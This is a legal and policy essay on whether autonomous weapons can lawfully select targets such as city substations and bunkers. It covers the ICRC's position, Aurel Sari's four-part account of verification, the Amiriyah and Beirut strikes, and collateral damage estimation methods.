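Fear and revenge also affect planned attacks on infrastructure less than they affect firefights. Planners usually work far from the fighting, and their mistakes often come from bad records. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said that its intelligence staff had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it, and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old location. Nothing in those databases would have led an autonomous weapon to abort the strike.

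The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) concludes that Russia's use of drones in Ukraine has worsened compliance with IHL, contrary to what Russia claims for autonomous weapons. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians there and injured 3,288, 120 per cent more casualties than in the previous year. However, people piloted most of those drones, so the figures don't measure how accurately machines select targets. Arkin could even cite the deliberate drone attacks on civilians as evidence of what human operators do. But replacing a cruel pilot with software would help only if the commander wanted to spare civilians. A commander who wanted to black out a city could load a target profile for transformers, and the drone would attack whatever matched it.

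### A state that binds itself may lose

The fourth argument is that rivals may not accept the same limits. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates argue that fixed standards of control would weaken their forces against adversaries who face no such constraints. India asks others to recognise that states "inhabit differing security realities". Anderson and Waxman argued that autonomy would arrive through many small improvements rather than as a distinct new weapon, and that the states most willing to misuse it would be the least likely to honour a ban.

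The current build-up gives this argument weight. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, will have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate armed service, as reported in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to Vincent an internal memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is forthcoming. (A smaller body with the same name has existed at U.S. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, since April.)

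Funding is growing faster than the organisation. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 financial year, up from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. With all other drone and counter-drone spending, the request totals nearly $74 billion.

Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia followed in late 2025. According to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, a specialised Russian command hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front and has sped up Russian attacks. China's advantage is industrial. According to a transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), China has more than 90 per cent of the world market for small non-military drones, and American drones cost between 5 and 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

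These programmes mostly aim to acquire large numbers of cheap drones, which is different from letting drones choose their targets. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), but most still have human pilots. Hegseth was talking about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment when he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". An army that required a person to choose every power station it attacked could still buy a million drones, adapt them every month and use them to defend its own cities.

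The argument from competition holds only if the rule would not bind the rival and if giving up autonomous selection would mean losing a real military advantage. The first condition depends partly on whether anyone could verify a treaty. The second is plausible for defence against swarms, for hunting mobile launchers, and wherever jamming cuts the link to an operator. It is doubtful for attacks on power stations, because a rival that lets its drones choose among them saves some staff work and may waste warheads on substations that supply nothing military.

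Governments sometimes accept such disadvantages alone. Under IHL, a state's duties to civilians still bind it when its enemy breaks them, so Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid did not entitle Ukraine to strike purely civilian substations in return. But five of Russia's neighbours and near neighbours left the treaty on anti-personnel mines when they felt threatened. The three Baltic states among them also co-sponsor the American draft articles, which suggests that they want rules for autonomous weapons that would not weaken them against Russia.

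Competition also makes another American assurance less convincing. In 2024 the United States acknowledged that a state that lacks rigour in developing and deploying autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation, but thought it premature to expect responsible states to do so. Pressure to field weapons before a rival does is a reason to expect less rigour. Under the plans Hegseth announced, American forces will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat.

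## Can a target be judged lawful before the weapon is launched?

Both sides accept that whoever launches an autonomous weapon must comply with IHL. They disagree about when that person can finish judging the target. A planner who has chosen one transformer hall can verify that it is a military objective and weigh the likely harm before launch. If the weapon will select the target itself, there is no particular target to judge at that point. The ICRC proposes that the user judge every possible target in advance. Critics reply that this is impossible and that some verification has to happen after launch.

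### The ICRC's argument from activation

The ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, because states and armies are abstractions that cannot carry out the duties of IHL themselves. A person must also judge whether the machine's technical work is good enough to rely on for that attack.

The ICRC infers from the definition of an autonomous weapon that people can make these judgements only before activation. It therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, even if the weapon circles for three hours before it strikes. Lawyers disagree, and some would say the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC supports its view by citing the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

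Since users do not know what the weapon will strike, the ICRC wants them to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. If a drone may attack any of ten substations over six hours, its user has to be satisfied that striking any of them would be lawful at any time in those six hours.

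Before launch, an officer might be able to judge whether a strike on a radar on a bare hill would be lawful, but not strikes on every substation in a province over a week. The ICRC's proposed treaty limits each reduce the number of cases the user has to judge. A smaller area contains fewer objects, and a shorter period leaves less time for them to change. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature leaves only objects whose status is likely to last, although the number of civilians nearby, such as those above a bunker, can still change.

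The weakest step is inferring from the definition of an autonomous weapon that activation is the last chance for human judgement. The weapon does not need a person after activation, but a person may still be able to act. Someone supervising a circling drone can keep judging what it is about to hit and call it off. Activation is the last chance only if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards, as with the drones in Zaporizhzhia.

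### Sari's four parts of verification

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks activation is the wrong moment for most of these judgements. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides target verification into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
- characterising the object in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective that may be attacked;
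- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the attacker has characterised, which Sari calls individuation.

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari's case depends on reading this to mean particular objects rather than types of object. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still does not know whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The example comes from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), where Sari makes the argument more briefly.

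This reading has good support. Under the American law-of-war manual, attackers should confirm that the object is the intended target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, the appeal judges looked at who had been targeted in each incident and did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. NATO's procedures also separate the type of target from the particular object. Staff validate a target from a folder of intelligence, perhaps weeks ahead, and immediately before the strike someone must positively identify the object in front of the weapon as the one in the folder.

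If a person picks the target, all four parts of verification can be complete before launch. If the weapon picks it, the user has no specific target to verify until the weapon finds one, so even a careful user cannot finish verification at activation.

Sari extends the same reasoning to proportionality, arguing that the rule does not apply until the weapon has selected a target, because nobody can compare harm and advantage without knowing which building it will hit. This goes too far, because it would mean that an officer who released a drone over a crowded city did not have to weigh anything under that rule at the moment of release. Sari does insist that the people who plan the attack remain bound to comply, but they often know enough at launch to make a rough comparison. They may know, for example, that every possible target stands next to flats, even if they don't know which one the drone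 will hit.

Sari also points to a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC says that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given beforehand are not enough by themselves. If the attack begins at activation, someone or something has to keep checking while the weapon is in flight. Sari concludes that a weapon that selects its own targets does this checking itself. Requiring people to make every legal determination before activation would make all autonomous weapons unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC, which would prohibit only some of these weapons, does not.

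### Who does what in Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari tests the analysis on two Israeli weapons. Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025). According to IAI, an army can launch it without knowing where the target is. Harpy flies to a set area, circles while scanning for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile systems, and dives on a match. Harpy aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

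SPICE-250 is a glide bomb made by Rafael, with a 75-kilogram warhead, a range of up to 100 kilometres and a camera. A person normally chooses its target. The pilot selects a type of target and allocates one to each bomb, according to Rafael's announcement in EDR Magazine's *Rafael unveils new artificial intelligence and deep learning technologies in SPICE 250*. Used this way, it is not an autonomous weapon. When asked whether the bomb would choose a second target if it could not find the first, a Rafael executive said it depended on the user's policy and rules of engagement. Automatic selection might come as an upgrade if customers wanted it, according to C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019).

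Sari therefore imagines a SPICE-250 that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would classify what it found, rank the candidates and attack some of them. Verification would then be divided as follows.

| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250, searching version |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff compile radar signatures; the weapon listens for signals | Staff build models of each target type; the weapon searches with its camera |
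| Assessing reliability | Staff decide how good a match must be; the weapon measures the match | Staff decide how good a match must be; the weapon scores visual features it has learned |
| Characterising in law | Staff, before launch | Staff, before launch |
| Confirming the object | The weapon, on finding a matching signal | The weapon, which must also track the object until impact |

The two weapons differ in how much a match proves. A signal from an enemy air-defence radar is direct evidence of what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250's camera relies on appearance, which Sari calls a proxy, so a match is only as reliable as the link between how an object looks and what it is. Sari also worries that a weapon that learns could change its own target profile and so change the legal category. Rafael says the learning takes place before the strike, so this concern applies more to future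 weapons.

Sari's division of labour works because Harpy and the searching SPICE-250 both search for targets that are military objectives by nature. Staff can characterise enemy radars in law once, before launch, and that characterisation holds for whichever radar the weapon finds. They cannot do this for substations, because a substation is a military objective only if it is currently supplying the enemy's forces and its loss would give the attacker a definite advantage, which no camera can recognise. A weapon searching for such substations would have to make the legal characterisation itself, and Sari's examples do not show how it could.

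### Return control, delegate or disengage

If some precautions can only be completed after activation, Sari sees three ways for an attacker to comply.

The weapon could return control to a person once it had found a possible target. It would send back what its sensors had detected, and the person would judge the target and the likely harm. This would cause a delay, which Sari considers operationally self-defeating. The weapon would also need a radio link, which jamming may cut.

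The attacker could instead delegate the judgement to the weapon. Sari accepts that current systems are not sophisticated enough to judge proportionality, which involves context and values. Even software that reasoned about proportionality as well as a good lawyer would still need to know who a substation supplied and what reserves they had, and a drone cannot learn this by looking at a transformer.

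The third possibility is to program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot resolve. This demands the least of the technology but would make the weapon much less useful. It would have to break off whenever an attack was expected to endanger civilians or incidentally damage civilian property, because both require a proportionality assessment. It would therefore attack hardly any city substations, since nearly all of them supply civilians. It would also need data beforehand on what each substation supplies, because its sensors would not show that one powers a hospital three kilometres away.

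For city infrastructure, the main disagreement with those who want binding limits is about delegation, because two of these options would have much the same result as their proposals. Returning control to a human amounts to requiring human approval, and disengaging would spare most of the objects that the ICRC wants to rule out as targets.

### What the ICRC can answer

The ICRC can accept that a weapon confirms which object it is about to hit without accepting that the weapon makes a legal judgement. Before launching a Harpy, an officer can conclude that anything in the area transmitting with a particular signature will be an enemy military radar. When the weapon later detects such a signal, it applies the officer's conclusion, and the ICRC could class this as a technical task. Sari replies that collecting data and matching it against a profile are part of the verification that Article 57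 requires, so technical tasks cannot be separated from legal ones. For Harpy, the dispute is largely about words, because both accounts divide the tasks between officer and weapon in the same way.

The dispute matters more for substations, where the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature is the main safeguard. It limits autonomous weapons to cases where recognising an object nearly settles whether it is a military objective. The ICRC contrasts these cases with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon could identify that bus correctly and still attack a civilian object, because the bus's use had changed.

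The ICRC can also answer the charge of inconsistency. Its proposals include human supervision after activation, so a person can continue the checking that Sari would leave to the weapon. If nobody can intervene, the ICRC would require the weapon to have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a back-up that deactivates it. But to give this answer, the ICRC must drop the claim that people can make their assessments *only* before activation. It would do better to claim that the user must be satisfied at activation that the attack is lawful, and that someone must be able to reverse that judgment afterwards.

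Sari holds that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets requires them to take part, other things being equal. In Sari's view, full delegation to a weapon is lawful only if it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. By this test, a person should normally verify a power station as a target, since planners usually have time to study it.

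The disagreement also affected the UN drafting. The June 2026 draft called for a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to the Lieber Institute article, this could mean that a person has to make the assessment, or only that a person has to answer for it. Sari considers only the second, more permissive reading tenable.

### A substation whose military customer leaves

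Suppose a substation supplies power to a mobile air-defence site and a hospital. At 6 p.m. the attacker's staff confirm that the site is drawing power from it. They conclude that the substation contributes to military action through its use, and that cutting the power during an air raid that night would offer a definite advantage. At 10 p.m. they launch a drone with no radio link, which may strike the substation's transformers at any time until 4 a.m.

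At 1 a.m. the air-defence unit leaves. The substation is now a civilian object, unless it supplies another military user or the unit is expected back. It still supplies the hospital, and it looks the same on the drone's camera as it did an hour earlier. At 2.30 a.m. the drone recognises a transformer and destroys it. Sari cites a similar example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere.

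Neither the ICRC's approach nor Sari's would excuse the launch. On the ICRC's approach, the staff should have asked at 10 p.m. whether the unit might leave before 4 a.m. Its departure was foreseeable because mobile air-defence units move to avoid being hit. The staff should have shortened the window, kept a way to call off the drone, or used another weapon. On Sari's approach, the duty to verify the target still applied at 2.30 a.m., and the drone had no way to do so.

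The ICRC's test and Sari's could give different results if nobody could have foreseen the departure. The ICRC's test depends on what the user could foresee at activation, so the user might have complied with it. Sari's is stricter in one respect, because the duty continues until the strike, but it still requires only what is feasible. The result under Sari's test would then depend largely on whether the attacker could feasibly have used a drone with a radio link.

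A rough calculation shows how quickly a judgement of this kind can go out of date. Suppose that units like this one move once every 24 hours on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that the unit is still there *t* hours after the last confirmation is then

chance = e^(−t ÷ 24)

This gives 96 per cent after one hour and about 70 per cent after the eight and a half hours between the staff's check and the strike. Whether 70 per cent is enough depends on whose rules apply. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The judgement would meet Norway's standard for more than 16 hours. If reasonable certainty meant 95 per cent, the judgement would no longer meet that standard after about 74 minutes. No manual gives such a figure, but an engineer programming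 a drone to shut itself down would need one.

The risk of error also grows with the number of possible targets. Suppose ten substations each supply a different unit, and the units move independently. An hour after confirmation, the chance that all ten are still in military use is 0.96 to the power of ten, or about 66 per cent. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one has become a civilian object, even though each judgement still looks safe on its own.

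### The hospital on the same supply

Now suppose the air-defence unit stays. The substation remains a military objective, and the question is whether striking it would be proportionate. The unit has generators that take ten minutes to start. The hospital has one generator with fuel for 24 hours, and replacing the transformer will take five days.

The military advantage is then ten minutes without radar. This could matter a great deal if aircraft are due to cross the area during those minutes, but very little an hour later. If the drone is allowed to strike whenever it gets a clear view, it may strike when there is little advantage to weigh against the harm.

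The harm begins a day after the explosion, when the hospital's fuel runs out, and could last four days. Ventilators and dialysis machines would stop, blood and medicines would spoil, and the taps might run dry if the water pumps were on the same supply. How bad these reverberating effects would be depends on whether a fuel tanker can reach the hospital, whether its generator works, and whether engineers can supply power from elsewhere. Staff planning the strike can try to find these things out before launch, and if they cannot, they at least know what information they lack. A drone that has recognised a transformer does not assess any of these factors.

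The harm from one strike can also depend on another. Suppose a second substation can take over the hospital's supply. Destroying either substation alone leaves the hospital with power, but destroying both cuts it off. A user who judged each strike separately could find both acceptable and still black out the hospital. To be satisfied about every possible strike, the user has to consider combinations of them.

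With ten substations and no limit on strikes, there are 1,023 possible combinations of targets. If the drone may strike no more than two, there are 55, and if it may strike only one, there are ten. A cap on strikes therefore limits the damage and can also reduce the number of outcomes to one that a few people could work through in an evening. Sari's approach, which begins the proportionality assessment once the weapon has selected a target, would require the second drone to have data on what the first had already destroyed.

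### When most of the flagged buildings are civilian

Sometimes an attacker does not know which objects the enemy is using and hopes that the weapon can find out. Imagine a district with 1,000 similar buildings, five of them in military use. A recogniser looks for outward signs such as aerials and parked army vehicles. It catches 95 per cent of the buildings in military use and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

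correctly flagged = 0.95 × 5 ≈ 5

wrongly flagged = 0.02 × 995 ≈ 20

Roughly four in five of the flagged buildings are civilian. The share is higher than in the earlier example of 1,000 buildings because military use is rarer here, even though this recogniser makes far fewer mistakes.

A flagged building has only about a one-in-five chance of being in military use, which is too low even for Norway's test that military use be more likely than not. To meet that test, the recogniser would have to flag fewer than five of the 995 civilian buildings, a false-alarm rate below about 0.5 per cent. Better software might achieve that if the outward signs were reliable.

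But suppose the soldiers leave their vehicles elsewhere, put up no aerials and draw the curtains. All 1,000 buildings now look alike. The recogniser can still label each one correctly as an apartment block, perhaps without a single error, but this says nothing about who is inside. If it is made sensitive enough to flag 95 per cent of the five buildings with soldiers in them, it will flag about 95 per cent of the others too, which is 945 civilian buildings. The general rule is:

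odds after flagging = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

When the two rates are equal, a flagged building has the same 0.5 per cent chance of being in military use as one picked at random. A sharper camera or a larger training set cannot improve on this, because the picture does not show whether the building is in military use.

Other evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic, an informant's report or a record of deliveries, might identify the five buildings. Software could help weigh this evidence, but most of it reaches a headquarters rather than a drone in flight. An attacker with enough evidence to identify the buildings can send a weapon to each address, and no longer needs one that chooses among a thousand buildings.

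## Bunker-busting strikes in cities

If the evidence points to one apartment block and the military objective is a command post beneath it, an air force would use heavy bombs that break through earth and concrete before they explode. No autonomous weapon is known to have carried out such a strike. But people have ordered them, and two, in Baghdad in 1991 and Beirut in 2024, show how much a person needs to know before approving one.

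### A target nobody can see

Unlike a transformer, a bunker under flats is hidden from view. A camera on the weapon would show only the building above, so the target profile would have to describe an ordinary apartment block. Staff have to infer what is underneath from intercepted messages, informants, construction records or the vehicles parked outside. The residents may not know the bunker is there and so have no reason to leave.

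Outsiders can rarely check a military's claim about its target after a strike. In May 2021 an Israeli strike destroyed a three-storey building in Gaza's al-Shati refugee camp, killing two women and eight children. The Israeli military said that senior Hamas officials were there, and separately that it had targeted a bunker under or near the building. None of the witnesses interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Gaza Apparent War Crimes During May Fighting* (2021) knew of any military target in the area.

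The harm is also more immediate than in an attack on the grid. A hospital that loses power may have a day's generator fuel, but people inside a collapsing building have no time to respond. American planners assume that blunt injuries from collapse and debris cause most casualties indoors, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). An attacker who discovers a mistake even one minute after the explosion cannot undo the harm.

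### The Amiriyah shelter

At about 4.30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American F-117 aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound guided bombs on a reinforced building in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad. The second bomb exploded inside, where families were spending the night. Iraq reported 204 deaths to a UN committee, while the director of Baghdad's forensic institute put the toll at 310, including about 130 children. *al-Amiriyah Shelter bombing* (2018), a later account by the campaign group GICJ, gives a toll of more than 400.

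The planners believed the building was a military command bunker. American officers told reporters that they had intercepted military communications from it and seen military vehicles and personnel there, but had noticed this activity only in the previous two or three weeks, according to *The Bombing of Iraqi Cities* (1991) by Middle East Watch, a branch of Human Rights Watch. The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992, reprinted in an ICRC teaching casebook) also mentions barbed wire, armed guards and camouflage. A European journalist who rushed to the site told Middle East Watch that he found no barbed wire, and no camouflage paint on the roof.

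The Americans knew that Iraq had built the building as an air-raid shelter, as a general said on the day of the attack, but they said they did not know that civilians were using it. Fawzi Muhtasseb, who lost his wife and five children, told Middle East Watch that he used to take them there at about 5 p.m. and that they came home at about 7 a.m. Another American general suggested that the civilians had gone in after dark, "when we weren't up there looking", but Middle East Watch asked why nobody had seen the civilians leave in the morning.

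The American and Iraqi accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the intelligence could have been right in late January and out of date by 13 February. Some residents said that the shelter had at first admitted only the elite, and a hospital director said it opened to the public about two weeks before the bombing. One resident had heard that it contained communications equipment until a couple of days before the attack. However, that last claim is hearsay, and Muhtasseb's family had used the shelter since the first days of the air war.

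In its report, the Pentagon called the building a legitimate military target and blamed Iraq for mixing civilians with military objects. It added that the coalition might have waited for the civilians to leave had it known about them, "although the law of war does not require such restraint". That claim is too broad. If planners had known that hundreds of people slept there, the rules on proportionality and precautions would have obliged them to consider attacking after 7 a.m. Waiting might have put the aircrew in more danger, since the coalition relied on darkness over Baghdad, but planners would have had to weigh that danger against the lives of the families.

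Middle East Watch argued that the United States should have given a warning. Under Article 65 of Additional Protocol I, a civil-defence shelter that the enemy uses for military purposes loses its protection only after a warning has gone unheeded. The United States had not joined the Protocol or said whether it considered this article customary law, so Middle East Watch relied on the wider duty to warn civilians when circumstances permit. That argument is persuasive for a fixed bunker, because although a warning would have given the officers a chance to escape, the building and most of its equipment would still have been there the next day.

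The two sides also disagreed about how to treat targets whose civilian status was in doubt. The Pentagon rejected the Protocol's presumption of civilian use, saying it demanded certainty that "seldom exists in combat". Middle East Watch replied that the US Air Force's own pamphlet on the law of war accepted the presumption. GICJ calls the attack a war crime, arguing that the United States knew the shelter's civilian status. The public evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the planners knew about the building's past use but did not find out enough about its current use.

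People chose the building, studied it, approved the attack and hit their intended target, so this strike was not autonomous. A rule requiring human approval would have made no difference unless it had also required the approver to find out who was inside at 4.30 in the morning.

### The Beirut headquarters

On 27 September 2024 Israeli aircraft bombed the central headquarters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, in Beirut's southern suburbs and killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. People ordered this strike too, and they knew more about the site than the Americans had known about Amiriyah. Israel said the headquarters was under residential buildings and called it a "legitimate military target under international law", according to JURIST's *Israel airstrike on residential building in Lebanon kills Hezbollah leader* (2024).

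The planners believed that Nasrallah was meeting other senior commanders in a bunker about 18 metres underground, and he was there. Reports disagree about the scale of the attack. Israeli media reported about 85 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, according to *Operation Northern Arrows* (2024), a page on the military reference site GlobalSecurity.org. The Express Tribune's *Israel used US-supplied bunker busters to assassinate Hezbollah leader Nasrallah* (2024) reported 15 missiles, six destroyed buildings, eight dead and 91 wounded. A few days after the strike, Lebanon's health ministry had counted at least 11 dead and 108 wounded. These figures were early and the attack had brought down several apartment buildings, so the final toll may be considerably higher.

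Michael Schmitt, the military lawyer who defended existing law against calls for a ban, judged the strike lawful in the Lieber Institute's *Killing Nasrallah and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argued that Nasrallah was a lawful target because he regularly approved Hezbollah's attacks, and that the bunker was also a military objective. A specific warning would have let Nasrallah escape, so Schmitt considered general warnings to leave the area sufficient, and he wrote that Israel had given them. He found it hard to think of another weapon or tactic that could have destroyed such a deep bunker, or a reason to expect another chance. He accepted that the expected civilian harm was extensive, but thought it reasonable to conclude that it was not excessive, because killing Hezbollah's leaders would throw its command into chaos as Israel stepped up its campaign.

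JURIST's article correctly objects that civilians remain protected even when there are military targets among them, but Schmitt does not deny this. The GlobalSecurity.org page invokes the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The disagreement is therefore about proportionality, and it is hard for outsiders to settle. Schmitt does not state how many civilians Israel expected to kill. Two lawyers could accept every step of his reasoning and still reach opposite conclusions if one assumed 20 deaths and the other 300.

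The approver also needed to know that the commanders were still in the bunker. If the meeting had ended an hour earlier, the same bombs would have brought down the same buildings for a much smaller military advantage.

### What an approver has to know

The American method for estimating civilian harm starts with five questions that staff must answer before any attack, covering the target's identity, the civilians within range, ways to spare them, the likely casualties, and whether the decision should go to a higher command. For a bunker beneath a city, an approver would need to ask something more like this:

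- What is beneath the building, and is the enemy using it now? A record of last month's activity does not answer this.
- How good is the evidence? If staff are 80 per cent sure that there is a bunker, there is a one-in-five chance of bringing down a block of flats for nothing. Two reports that rely on the same informant should count as one.
- Who will be in the building, in the buildings next to it and in the bunker itself at the hour of the strike?
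- Would a smaller weapon be enough? Could the attack wait for another time of day, or could the attacker give a warning?
- Does this officer have the authority to accept the expected civilian harm?

The officer cannot answer most of these questions by looking at an image of the target. At Amiriyah, the planners did not know who was inside. In Beirut, the planners knew there were homes above the bunker, so the approver needed an estimate of how many people would be in them and reliable evidence that the commanders' meeting justified the harm.

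### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

Many armed forces have formal procedures for estimating collateral damage. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, published its procedure in *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014). The 2015 American instruction, since revised, sets out five levels of analysis.

Analysts start by measuring the area in which a weapon might harm civilians or damage civilian objects. If the area contains none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it does contain some, the analysts move up through the levels, looking for a weapon or method that would reduce the danger. At the fifth level they estimate the number of casualties, meaning people killed or injured. A dual-use target always requires this last step. In simplified form, the formula is:

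casualties = (square feet affected ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 where the danger is greatest and 0.25 for some buildings further away. Tables list the typical number of people in different kinds of building by day and by night, and analysts can replace these figures with better local information. Analysts also make separate estimates for special events, such as a religious service.

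Under the 2015 instruction, each operation had a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. If every estimate exceeded it, the decision went to the secretary of defense or the president unless they had delegated it. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed these numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018 and that the version of the instruction that dropped them is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot see what now sends a case to a higher level. The estimates continue, as shown by a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) that still lists the casualty worksheet among the training materials.

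Sending hard cases upwards gives the decision to someone who is more accountable for it and can better judge the target's importance to the whole campaign, but it gives that person no new information about the building. A defence secretary who received the Amiriyah file would have read the same wrong information about civilians as the planners. According to a note in the 2015 instruction, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. In those cases the casualty estimate may be accurate for the chosen building but no help, because that building was the wrong target.

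The American instruction also warns that estimates are "perishable", but an earlier edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), allowed supporting images to be up to 90 days old, or 180 if nothing seemed to have changed. An old image can show that a building has eight floors, but not whether people are sleeping in its basement. Standard population figures can also mislead, because war changes where people sleep. The families at Amiriyah spent their nights in the shelter because of the air raids.

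Other omissions matter for infrastructure. The method assumes the weapon works and leaves out secondary explosions and passers-by whose presence analysts cannot predict. It provides for special studies of floods and toxic releases, but its casualty formula counts people close to the explosion. The formula would not count patients in a hospital across town that loses power, so someone would have to assess the harm to them separately.

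### One approval, twelve hours

Imagine a block of flats with 15,000 square feet of floor space, all of it in the zone where the casualty factor is 1. If there is one person per 1,000 square feet in the early afternoon and six in the middle of the night, the estimates are:

at 14:00: 15 × 1 × 1 = 15 casualties

at 02:00: 15 × 6 × 1 = 90 casualties

There is a command post below. At 14:00 an officer activates an uncrewed aircraft carrying penetrating bombs. It may strike at any time in the next twelve hours, as soon as its software recognises an enemy commander's car at the entrance. The officer has looked at the building as it is at 14:00 and accepted 15 expected casualties. If the number of people inside rises steadily until 02:00, the expected number *t* hours after activation is:

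casualties = 15 + 6.25*t*

The average over the twelve hours is about 53, three and a half times the number the officer accepted. That figure is right if the car is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If the commander prefers to travel after dark, the strike will probably come when the building is nearly full.

Suppose the officer may approve strikes expected to cause up to 30 casualties. The estimate passes 30 at 16:24, so for more than nine and a half of the twelve hours the weapon could carry out an attack that the officer had no authority to approve. Real buildings fill in the early evening rather than steadily, so the time would differ, but the problem would remain. A single approval covers both an attack expected to harm 15 people and one expected to harm 90, and a military advantage that justifies the first may not justify the second.

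The military advantage of a strike can also shrink while the harm grows. For example, the car might arrive with only its driver. A person watching might notice this and wait, but the software would still strike because the car matches its target.

On the ICRC's approach, the officer would have to be satisfied at 14:00 that even the 02:00 strike would be lawful. If not, the obvious remedy is to shorten the window. With a deadline of 16:00, the most casualties the officer would have to accept is about 28. The 2015 American instruction similarly required analysts to mark a target "Day attack only" if the night estimate alone exceeded the cut-off. But where a command had no better information, "day" lasted until the end of evening twilight, when many families would already be home.

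### Could software call off the strike?

A deadline protects civilians only if they keep to their usual routine. If people from the next street move in at 15:00 because their own building has lost its water supply, a weapon limited only by a deadline will still attack.

Software could do better by monitoring the building after the officer has stopped watching. A drone with a thermal camera could observe the entrances through the night, and software could count the people going in and out. The officer would set a limit of 30, and the weapon would not fire if the count exceeded it. At Amiriyah, continuous observation might have revealed that families arrived every evening and left every morning.

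Under this arrangement, a person would judge proportionality by deciding how much harm the target could justify, and the software would only cancel attacks that exceeded that limit. If it wrongly cancelled a strike, the attacker would lose an opportunity, but the error would kill no civilians. The weapon would also stay closer to what the officer had approved than it would in a twelve-hour window with no further checks.

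Counting people in a building is hard, however. A camera at the door only counts people entering and leaving, so the software also needs a starting count. If it starts at midnight, it may record no arrivals while 80 people are asleep upstairs. The camera may miss people who use a back door or an underground garage, and a thermal camera cannot detect people through concrete floors. If the count could be ten too low, the officer would have to set the limit at 20 to be confident of staying below 30. In the example, the weapon would then have to hold its fire from 14:48, less than an hour after activation.

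Even a perfect count of the people upstairs would not measure the strike's military value, which the expected casualties have to be weighed against. The officer may have accepted 30 casualties because a senior commander was expected, and 30 would be far too many if only the driver was there. The count also would not show whether the command post was still in use or whether civilians were sheltering inside it. At Amiriyah, the software would have had to tell families from military staff in a building that, by the American account, both used. It could call off the strike only while it was still technically possible to stop the bombs.

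The same camera could help an officer without the weapon deciding for itself when to attack. If the count and the pictures went to the officer shortly before the strike, the officer could check who had got out of the car, ask whether the intelligence was still good, and refer the decision to a superior if the building had filled with people. The software could still cancel the strike if the officer missed something.

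## Do people who approve strikes exercise judgement?

An officer who receives live pictures and a count of the people in a building can still approve the strike without thinking about either. Proposals for human approval assume that the person will reject the strikes that should not go ahead.

Most of the field evidence comes from decision-support systems, and none of the cases below involved an autonomous weapon. The evidence is still relevant because an operator deciding whether to approve a drone's choice of target, such as a transformer, has much the same job as an analyst reviewing a target proposed by a decision-support system. The analyst usually has more time and can consult other records, so if analysts approve bad targets, there is little reason to expect drone operators to do better.

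### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

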